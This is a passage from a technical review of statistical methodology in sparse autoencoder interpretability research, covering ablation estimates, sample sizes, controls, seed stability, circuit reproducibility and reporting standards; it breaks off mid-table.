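Guo, Li and Chen proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs from ordinary prompts don't generally determine the effect of an intervention. These data show how the output changes only along directions in which the activations naturally vary. If an edit moves the activations in a direction where they never vary, the data don't show how the output will change.

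One of their examples has two dimensions. Suppose the two coordinates of the activation are always equal, and the output is the second coordinate. A linear probe (here, a regression that predicts the output from the first coordinate) fits perfectly with a slope of 1. This slope implies that raising the first coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1. In fact, raising only the first coordinate has no effect, because the output depends only on the second.

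More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Consider the functions

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

These functions all give the same output whenever the coordinates are equal, but raising $x_1$ by 1 changes the output by $t$. Every value of $t$, positive or negative, fits the data, so the data can't determine even the sign of the effect. Something similar can happen in a language model when two features are usually active together and only one of them affects the next word.

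Guo and colleagues measured how much of a steering edit lies outside the variation in their own data. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11, and found a median share of over 99.9%. The share is this high mostly because the groups are small, since 11 activation vectors can vary in at most ten directions and the models have hundreds or thousands of directions. Larger samples would cover more of them, but a researcher with the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

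### One backward pass covers every feature

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as the activations move slightly in any direction. Multiplying it by the edit gives an estimate of the effect:

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

For ablation, this is $-f_i(x)\,d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$, summed over tokens. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses to update weights. Each feature then needs only a dot product at each token. Ablating Bloom's 24,576 features one at a time on 300 prompts would take about 7.4 million runs of GPT-2, though an analyst could skip inactive features. The gradient method takes 300 forward passes and 300 backward passes, which suits a small computing budget.

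Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with real ablations on four models, using tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They also tested predictions from linear probes.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
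| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probes seem to do worse than guessing because they read only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no effect, which counted as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all tokens largely avoided this problem. But on the two Gemma models, the sign they predicted differed from the gradient's for 46% to 54% of features, so even a fairer probe would be unreliable.

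Gradients also helped to choose features. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating a set chosen by gradient had a larger effect on new prompts than ablating a set chosen by correlation. This isn't surprising, since only the gradient method selects for a large effect. A large effect doesn't show that a feature's label is correct.

### Large edits break the estimate

A gradient describes the effect of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered in very small steps, the estimates matched the real effects almost exactly, but these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When they steered by each feature's maximum activation, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4% to 24% of the features they had selected, depending on the model. At five times the maximum activation, this happened for 65% to 74% of them.

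Ablation can also be a large edit, so a gradient can misestimate its effect. Another of their toy examples has an activation that is 0 or 2 equally often and an output of $x^2/4$. Setting the activation to zero changes the output by 0 or −1, an average of −0.5. The gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimate there is −2 and the average estimate is −1, twice the real effect. The probe's estimate matches the ablation effect exactly. Such curvature may partly explain why the gradient estimates correlated only moderately with real effects on the Gemma models.

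The gradient is therefore best used to shortlist features. The analyst can then ablate or steer those features at the strength that the claim is about.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose each prompt gives a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if ablation changes the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent scores is likely to be from the true average $\theta$:

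$$P\bigl(\lvert \text{average} - \theta \rvert \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $n = \ln(40) / (2\varepsilon^2)$. A 95% interval of ±0.05 requires 738 prompts, and one of ±0.1 requires 185. These numbers are conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation gives at most 385 and 97 prompts, and fewer if the scores vary little.

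Some scores range from −1 to 1, such as a feature's effect minus a control's effect on the same prompt. Hoeffding's inequality then requires four times as many prompts, or 2,952 for ±0.05. These differences often vary much less than their range allows, so a method that uses the observed variation can need far fewer prompts.

These numbers assume independent prompts, and 738 prompts about the same eight objects would provide much less information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had an extreme case of this problem. Of its 600 selected features, 118 were associated with the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". The token appeared 140 times in a single article and never in the text reserved for the ablation test, so the test couldn't evaluate any of those features.

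The feature must also be active on enough prompts. If it is active on 5% of them, ablation can have an effect on only about 37 of 738. The average effect over all prompts could be precise even if the average over prompts that activate the feature is very uncertain. A study should say which average it estimates.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher chooses the number of prompts without looking at the results. Suppose an ablation has no effect, but a researcher checks the interval after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as it excludes zero. Each check adds another opportunity for a false positive, so the chance of getting one rises from 5% with a single check to about 19% with ten, and approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

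*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which give an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the estimate after every prompt and stop at any time.

The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes. At sample size $n$ it allows an error of

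$$\delta_n = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These allowances add up to 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval of $\pm\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_n)/(2n)}$. This version needs 889 prompts instead of 185 for an interval of ±0.1, and 4,172 instead of 738 for ±0.05.

In a second version, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against a candidate value $m$ for the true average. After each score $Y_t$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)$, where $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The method therefore rules out any $m$ against which the gambler reaches $20. The remaining values form the interval, which narrows quickly when the scores vary little.

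Asiaee tested both versions on groups of attention heads, the parts of GPT-2 small that move information between tokens. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour that returned when the heads' normal activations replaced those from a corrupted prompt. For a group of 13 heads with an average score of 0.972, the betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the average was at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875. Across these and other experiments, the betting version needed 10 to 30 times fewer prompts.

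Those reductions are relative to the simple confidence sequence, not to an ordinary interval. If every score is 1, the betting version needs 64 prompts to show that the average is at least 0.90. An exact interval with a fixed sample size would need 36, so being able to stop at any time requires somewhat less than twice as many prompts in this case. Any method also needs more prompts when the true average is close to the threshold. A group of seven heads with an average of 0.959 needed 118 prompts to show an average above 0.90, but 1,545 to show one above 0.95.

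The betting intervals also kept their stated coverage under repeated checking. Asiaee ran 500 trials on an image classifier, checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of trials.

The method also works for SAE features if the score has fixed limits. But forcing scores into those limits can hide harm. In the GPT-2 experiment, a prompt scored 0 instead of a negative number when the replacement made the behaviour worse. A researcher who tests several features also needs to correct for multiple testing. For 20 features and a sample size fixed in advance, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of prompts that Hoeffding's inequality requires for ±0.05 from 738 to 1,337.

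### An edit needs a control

A large enough edit in almost any direction will change a model's output, so the usual control for steering is an edit of the same size in a random direction. But edits of the same size can disrupt the output by different amounts. On Llama, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found that strongly suppressing one feature damaged 12.5% of outputs on unrelated control prompts, and suppressing three together damaged 20.8%, while random edits of the same size damaged none. With strong amplification, the detector used to identify damaged outputs flagged 2.5% for random directions and none for the features, although amplifying the features made the text less varied.

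Random directions may also be unfair in the opposite way. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) notes that they usually point away from the region where the model's activations lie, so they might disrupt the model more than a feature's direction would. It adds a second control that uses the decoder directions of 20 other live features from the same SAE, matching the size of the original edit at every token. Using both controls is safer because the bias could go either way.

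A single random direction isn't enough of a control for a steering experiment. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along one random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended steering had a much larger effect, differing from the random direction by 18 to 34 points. With five random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, because a feature whose effect is no different from a random direction's would rank first among the six that often by chance. With 20, the lowest is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

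For ablation, a better control is another feature that is active about as often and as strongly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used three for each feature and scored every ablation by

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{other}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where the associated token comes next, and $\Delta L_{other}$ is the increase elsewhere. To pass, a feature had to harm predictions of its own token significantly more than other predictions ($S$ above 1.96). The 0.5% pass rate reported earlier for these controls depends on a majority vote among the three controls. With one control per feature, 2% passed, close to the 2.5% expected by chance.

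The subtraction in this score accounts for damage to unrelated predictions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests for this damage more directly by comparing steering with control directions chosen to disturb unrelated prompts equally. Steering produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, while the controls stayed near zero, so general disruption can't explain the gain. The paper uses ordinary steering vectors, built from the difference between two sets of examples, but the same control would work for an SAE feature.

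### What can a null result exclude?

A null result rules out only effects that the test could have detected, so the first check is whether the feature was active on the test prompts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compared SAE features with known true features in a toy model. Some SAE features matched a true feature almost perfectly in direction, but ablating them had exactly zero effect because they were never active when that true feature was present. This happened for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

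Some of these inactive features could still steer the output. The toy model represented certain pairs of concepts as opposite directions. An SAE feature that detects one concept in a pair is never active for the other, but subtracting the feature's direction can produce that other concept. So even if ablating a feature has no effect, steering with it might.

A positive control is an edit that should have an effect, so it shows whether the test is sensitive enough to detect one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used the gradient to find a direction that should affect the prediction of each feature's associated token, then ablated that direction. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these effects. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, it detected only 7%, and in 93% of cases the ablation harmed other predictions more than the intended one. A null result for a feature at that layer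 is therefore hard to interpret.

Even a sensitive test can exclude only effects outside its confidence interval. If ablation changes the answer on 2% of 185 independent prompts, Hoeffding's interval excludes a true rate above about 12%, but the true rate could still be 5% or 10%. The test also provides no evidence about outputs that the researcher didn't measure.

Ablating one feature can have little effect because other features carry the same information. Ablating all of these features together would test this, with other groups of similarly active features ablated as controls.

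## How much do findings depend on the researcher's other choices?

Besides the training seed and budget, a researcher must choose how many features may be active at once, which text to train on and how to handle unusually large activations. The analysis requires more choices, such as how to ablate a feature and how to average over tokens. Several of these choices can change which features a study finds. Trying many combinations and reporting only the best one also makes the findings seem more certain than the evidence allows.

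### The wrong L0 can give the wrong features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns features that mix several concepts. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off between better reconstruction with more active features and easier interpretation with fewer.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest test used synthetic data with five true features, of which two were active on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its features for the other four each picked up part of the fifth one's direction. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative component of that direction instead. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might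 therefore contain a negative component for Harry Potter, because the two topics rarely occur together.

A larger test had 50 true features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE recovered all 50 when its L0 was correct. It still learned many of them with an L0 of 18, but with an L0 of 5 every feature it learned was a mixture. At an L0 of 5, a researcher comparing SAEs by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. The SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to five active features, had an error of 4.88. An SAE can mix correlated features to partly reconstruct the ones it has no room to activate.

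The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows the true L0 of their activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0, with three seeds for each. Across more than 100 sparse probing tasks, both models' SAEs did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including Bloom's for GPT-2 small, although the best L0 for such a small model could well be lower than 200.

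They also propose a way to look for the right L0 without labelled data. A feature that mixes concepts points partly towards many unrelated inputs, so its decoder direction has a larger dot product with activations where the feature should be inactive. The researcher trains SAEs with different L0s, sorts these dot products for each SAE and compares the values at a fixed rank far down the list. In the synthetic data, this value was lowest at the true L0. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it stayed low over a wide range of L0s, so the method is mainly useful for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. There may also be no single right L0, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

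Comparing seeds may not reveal that L0 is too low. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with fewer active features overlap more between runs, so several runs could learn the same mixtures of features.

### Which text, and which tokens?

An SAE can learn only concepts that occur in its training text. On GPT-2 small, an SAE trained on web pages and one trained on simple children's stories share fewer features than two SAEs that differ only in their seed. If an SAE trained on stories lacks a feature for legal citations, that is little evidence that the language model lacks the concept. A feature found only by SAEs trained on one kind of text may reflect that text more than the model.

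Researchers also decide which tokens to leave out. A few tokens, often the first in a passage, produce *massive activations*, which have far larger values than usual in a few dimensions. These can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effects in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs on five million tokens, typically with five seeds, and ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the model's prediction loss.

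In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random features, even though the most important features should be the easiest to find again. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models showed the same pattern. In the two Gemma models, where the main direction was less dominant, about 90% of the top features had a match.

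Suppose, for example, that the main direction is (1, 0, 0) and an activation is (8, 0, 0). One SAE could reconstruct it with two features, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), each with an activation of 5. Another could use (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both reconstructions are perfect, but each feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with each feature in the other. Ablating (0.8, 0.6, 0) would leave (4, −3, 0), which has an error along the second dimension that the ablated feature had been cancelling. The ablated feature therefore looks important even though it represents nothing in particular. In four models where Delisle and Tan tested this explanation, removing only the part of a feature outside the main direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

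The same direction also inflates explained variance. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ was 0.97, so the SAE's error on the variance not included in $w_1$ was about 33 times the reported figure. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance not included in $w_1$ unexplained.

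Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the main direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An analyst with a published SAE can instead drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the main direction is at least 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. On GPT-2, ablating the new top features raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the old ones. Much of the old features' apparent importance had therefore come from this artefact.

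The result also depended on the type of SAE and the type of ablation. In ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, 95% to 100% of the top features had a match in the models tested, so the problem hardly arose. TopK SAEs on GPT-2 gave different results under two reasonable ablations. When the ablation replaced a feature's activation on every token with random draws from its usual values, only 4% of the top 50 features had a match. When it replaced the activation only where the feature was active, using non-zero values, 83% had a match.

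The problem isn't confined to these small SAEs trained on little text. In the Qwen Scope collection of published SAEs, the error outside the main direction was typically about 99 times the overall error. Once Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes, the two errors were nearly equal. The errors were already close for Gemma Scope and for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, measured on normalised activations. Even after the main remedy, only 44% to 68% of all features had a match in another run, so massive activations don't explain seed variation in general.

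### How stable are circuits?

The best measurements of how much analysis choices matter come from a related method, *circuit discovery*. A circuit is the set of model components and the connections between them that produces a behaviour. Circuit discovery usually scores each connection's importance on each prompt, averages those scores across prompts, and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

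In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated this process on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks. They measured agreement as the Jaccard overlap between the circuits' connections. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement, 0.79 with newly generated datasets, and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

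Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because new prompts also introduce sampling variation. Part of the reason may be that each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The averages also aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the three tasks.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit for the indirect object task. The two circuits had nine and six connections, so they shared just one. A few borderline connections can change the overlap a lot in circuits this small, but overlap was also low between larger circuits on another task, which had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three.

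Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard their own average would not meet.

### Seven choices and thousands of analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether such differences change a study's conclusion. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach decisions. These documents are of little use to a regulator if two competent analysts would explain the same system differently.

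Mahale varied seven choices in an analysis of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, taking every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then summarized each circuit by its size (small, medium or large) and the layers mainly responsible (early, middle or late). Two analyses picked at random led to different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion was a large circuit in the early layers (41% of analyses), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28%).

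Fixing any one choice removed little of the disagreement:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Prompt seed | 73.1% |

The last row doesn't show that a new sample of prompts is harmless, because the six other choices still vary and can cause disagreement even when the prompts are fixed.

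The 73.2% also overstates how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens, since much of it reflects differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the method finds something real. But the 27% is an average that includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always gave the same conclusion. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, disagreement ranged from 34% to 58%.

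One evaluation metric produced 52% of the circuits because most candidates failed the other three, so a different mix of defensible analyses would give a different percentage.

### Do these results apply to SAE features?

The percentages for circuit discovery don't carry over to studies that use a published SAE. The SAE's feature directions are fixed before the analyst chooses the prompts, the metric and the type of ablation, whereas the circuit an analyst finds depends on those choices.

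The risk also applies when an analyst ranks features. As in circuit discovery, the analyst averages noisy scores over a limited set of prompts and then applies a cut-off, so small differences in the scores can change which features are selected. Méloux and colleagues expect any method with these two steps to amplify noise. In the GPT-2 keys study, new prompt seeds changed the top feature, and Delisle and Tan's comparison of two ablation methods shows that the effect can be large. A circuit made of SAE features could vary both because a new SAE changes the available features and because a new analysis changes which ones are included. No one seems to have built a grid like Mahale's for SAE features yet.

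### Reporting the best of 12 analyses

Suppose a feature has no real association with a model's errors. An analyst tests it with three ways of averaging over tokens, two rules for excluding prompts and two definitions of an error, which makes 12 analyses. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

Analyses of the same prompts are usually correlated. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 32%, which is still about six times the 5% that a reader would assume after seeing only the successful analysis.

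The winner's curse applies here too. If each estimate of Cohen's $d$ has a standard error of 0.14, as in the GPT-2 example, the highest of 12 independent estimates would average 0.23 when the true value is zero. With a correlation of 0.5 between estimates, it would average 0.16. Correcting for the number of features doesn't solve this, because that correction doesn't account for the choice of analysis.

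A similar selection can happen during SAE training. If the features look disappointing, a researcher may change the width, L0 or training text and retrain until they look sensible. Although SAE training is called unsupervised because it uses no concept labels, the researcher's expectations then act as informal supervision, so a match between those expectations and the final features is weaker evidence than it seems. A missing concept that the researcher expected is also a reason to retrain, because the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to capture it.

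This criticism also applies to causal methods that search every layer for a direction with the desired effect, because they give the researcher much the same freedom. Researchers can still explore, provided they test the result on new data and report how many attempts they made before finding it.

### Reporting every variant

One remedy is to list the reasonable analyses, run them all and report every result, which psychologists call a *multiverse analysis*. In the example above, readers would see that only one of 12 analyses gave a significant result, which is weak evidence. Running all the analyses needn't take much compute, because the analyst can store the feature activations once and reuse them. Only choices that alter the model's computation, such as the type of ablation, require running the model again.

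The share of analyses that agree isn't the probability that the conclusion is true. The analyses aren't a random sample of all possible ones, and adding several near-copies of a favourable analysis would raise the share. Mahale therefore calculates no p-values across analyses. The analyses can also all be wrong for the same reason, for instance because they use the same flawed SAE.

Averages over many analyses can mislead as well. Across all circuit sizes, the discovered circuits gave less consistent conclusions than random ones, with 73% disagreement against 68%. When circuits of equal size were compared, the discovered ones were more consistent. An SAE study could have the same problem if it averages analyses that select five features with analyses that select 500.

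### Fixing predictions in advance

*Preregistration* means recording predictions and scoring rules, with a date, before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because it happened to work. Three studies from 2026 show its uses and limits.

*PhysSAE* tested a pattern found during exploration, that physics networks seemed to represent the individual terms of their own equation. The researchers wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five came true. For one term, a linear probe on a network's last hidden layer explained 99% of the variance, compared with 15% for control networks. Successful predictions on new equations are stronger evidence than fitting the same pattern to the original ones. But the probe used the whole layer, so its result supports a claim about the network, not about any one SAE feature.

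*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) fixed its outcome categories in advance, but they did not fit the results. The study used synthetic data with 256 true features in 64 dimensions to find out when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges related ones. It defined both outcomes exactly. Recovery, for example, required a separate match for every true feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Neither outcome occurred in any of the 200 training runs. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the similarity between a typical true feature and its best match was only about 0.5 to 0.7. They also used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the true solution.

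Plascencia reports zero cases of either outcome and describes the unexpected pattern separately. Without fixed definitions, Plascencia might have been tempted to lower the threshold and report some recoveries. With no cases in 200 runs, the 95% upper limit on the probability of either outcome is about 1.5%, if all runs have the same probability. For a single setting with 20 runs, the limit is about 14%.

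The registered plan would also have taken too long to finish. It called for 165 settings, and Plascencia measured ten, which took at least ten hours each. Plascencia then used a faster training method to cover all 165 settings in 3,300 runs, and again found no recoveries or merges. Because this method departed from the plan, Plascencia labels those runs as outside the protocol and doesn't count them as completing it.

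Mahale's study shows that a registered analysis can still be poor. Mahale predicted that conclusions would vary more between analyses than the circuits' actual behaviour did. The registered test supported this, but the difference fell short of the required threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports both results and keeps a dated list of departures from the plan.

Preregistration is easier to undermine in a small SAE study than in a medical trial, because a researcher can privately run a ten-minute laptop analysis before registering it. Predictions are more convincing when they concern data that didn't exist when they were registered, such as prompts about new objects or an SAE with a new seed. Even then, preregistration only limits selective reporting, and doesn't correct an unsuitable L0 or make a sample of eight objects representative.

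### From one small model to others

A study of GPT-2 small has a sample of one language model, however many prompts and SAEs it uses. That is enough to draw conclusions about GPT-2 small, but extending them to language models in general requires some reason to expect the same results in other models.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways a mechanism could be the same in two models. The framework applies to any model component, and the table adapts it to a hypothetical SAE feature for apologies.

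| Type of similarity | What to test for an apology feature |
|---|---|
| Functional | Does the other model have a feature that is active on the same text and has the same effect on the output? |
| Developmental | Do both features appear at a similar point in the language model's training? |
| Positional | Are they in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? |
| Relational | Do they interact with similar features in other layers? |
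| Configurational | Do they have similar geometric relationships, for instance with features for thanks? |

Trott regards functional similarity as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. For SAEs, it is also the practical place to start, because separately trained language models use unrelated coordinates for their activations. Even when two models are the same size, an analyst can't compare their SAEs by the cosine similarity of decoder directions and has to compare feature activations on the same text.

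Trott tried two of the five on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He used a laptop and nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in the language model's seed, which none of the SAE seed comparisons changed. The heads appeared after roughly two billion tokens in every run, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

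The average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size overstates how similar their timing is, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. These heads are also very simple mechanisms, and Trott measured where they attend, not how they affect the model's predictions. An SAE feature for a rarer concept could vary much more between runs.

Findings about SAE methods also need to be tested on more than one model. Delisle and Tan's method for ranking features by importance was almost useless on GPT-2 but worked well on Gemma-2-9B, and Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in Llama than in GPT-2 small. A researcher who tried only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method. Mahale has registered a replication of the circuit study on Pythia-160M and specified what would count as a failure, but hasn't yet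 run it.

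## What should a small study report, and how far should readers trust it?

For most of what a small study should report, the researcher only has to write it down. Training with extra seeds takes more compute, but it is necessary only for some claims, and two extra seeds provide more information than one would expect from a standard confidence interval.

### What the existing rules ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects any paper that omits its checklist. In one item, the conference asks authors for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. Authors should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the choice of test data. Authors who report a narrow interval over 4,000 prompts from only one SAE would therefore have to disclose that the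 interval does not include variation across training seeds.

Another item covers compute. Authors should state how much each run used, estimate the total, and disclose whether the project used more than the paper reports, for instance on failed experiments. In an SAE study, a complete answer would include how many SAEs the researcher trained and discarded.

Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. The guidelines, like the NeurIPS (2022) version, give the example of error bars that would take too much compute. That justification is reasonable for someone training a large language model, but rarely for a small SAE study, because calculating an interval over prompts takes almost no extra compute and training another SAE often takes only a few GPU-hours.

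The main computational linguistics conferences use ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Under it, authors should state whether each result comes from a single run, an average or the best of several seeds. They should also report their search for good settings, even for experiments they stopped early, and the software versions they used.

Neither checklist mentions SAEs, but SAE researchers have proposed their own rules. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the average similarity between runs (PW-MCC) when someone develops a new type of SAE, compares SAEs in a benchmark or trains one for others to use. For a one-off study that applies an existing type of SAE, they think longer training or a wider search of settings can be a better use of compute than repeated runs, though they would still count the missing score as a limitation.

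PW-MCC is of limited use in a study of one feature, because a high average across features doesn't show whether that feature has a match. A researcher who has trained a second SAE to calculate the average can look up the feature's match without extra compute, and should report it alongside the average.

Korznikov and colleagues propose a protocol for testing claims, based on standard scores, that a new type of SAE learns meaningful features. A researcher compares the new SAE with three partly random controls, using several seeds "where feasible", and interprets the gap on each score separately. At about 12 hours per SAE on an A100, the new SAE and its three controls take about 48 GPU-hours with one seed and 144 with three. A small study would usually need a smaller language model or a narrower SAE to follow the protocol.

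Read alone, Korznikov and colleagues' checklist gives too favourable an impression, because its "yes" answers leave out relevant details. They answer "yes" on error bars and point to tables of averages over three seeds, but their interpretability scores come from a single run, which they disclose elsewhere in the paper. They also answer "yes" on compute, but give only the hours per SAE and no total.

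### How often do papers follow such rules?

Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers report training seeds or confidence intervals, so any field-wide percentage would be a guess. Two 2026 studies, however, counted related problems.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a claim that one SAE feature causes a behaviour usually assumes that the SAE has found units the model uses, not one of several ways to divide up its activations. None of the papers had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires.

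Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say the sample can't show how common the problem is. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be hard to spot.

Their proposed remedy takes little work. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In an SAE study, the last step might be a single sentence, such as "If another SAE divides the concept differently, the effect may belong to a group of features."

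In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns the code of interpretability projects. It found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the 30 projects it checked. AI agents had produced 20 of those projects, and a project failed a check if any of three evaluations failed it, so the figure doesn't estimate how often published findings fail. Many of the failures were practical problems, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape.

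Other failures affected the results. In one project by an AI agent, rerunning the analysis gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66, because the original had used only some of the examples. The new figure was better, but a reader of the original report couldn't have known which examples the 0.66 covered.

### What can a few extra seeds show?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one SAE, trains $n$ more with new seeds, and finds a match in all of them. If the feature's reappearance rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^n$. A one-sided 95% lower bound excludes every rate for which that chance is below 5%:

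$$p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which ACL Rolling Review suggests for results such as accuracy. The lower bound is 0.22 for two matches in two runs and 0.47 for four in four. Showing that the rate is at least 0.95 takes 59 matches in 59 runs, or 92 in 93 if one run does not match.

Even a very large study can leave some doubt about a single feature. A feature that returned in 91 of Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 comparisons would count as stable, but the lower confidence bound on its return rate would be only about 0.91.

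Two or three runs are enough to estimate the average share of a dictionary's features that have a match in another run. If 16,384 features matched independently, the standard error of that share in one new run would be at most 0.4 percentage points. The main remaining uncertainty is how much runs differ from each other, which two or three runs can roughly show.

The lower bound for a single feature ignores what researchers already know about features in general. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, 52% of features were stable, 10% almost never returned, and 38% fell in between. Suppose the typical rates in these groups are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.63, which reproduces the overall average of 0.75. After two matches in two new runs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the feature is in the stable group:

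$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.98^2}{0.52 \times 0.98^2 + 0.38 \times 0.63^2 + 0.10 \times 0.02^2} \approx 0.77$$

The table gives the same calculation for other results. Its last column averages the three rates, weighted by the updated probability of each group.

| Matches in new runs | Lower bound without prior knowledge | Probability that the feature is stable | Probability of a match in the next run |
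|---|---|---|---|
| No new runs | None | 52% | 75% |
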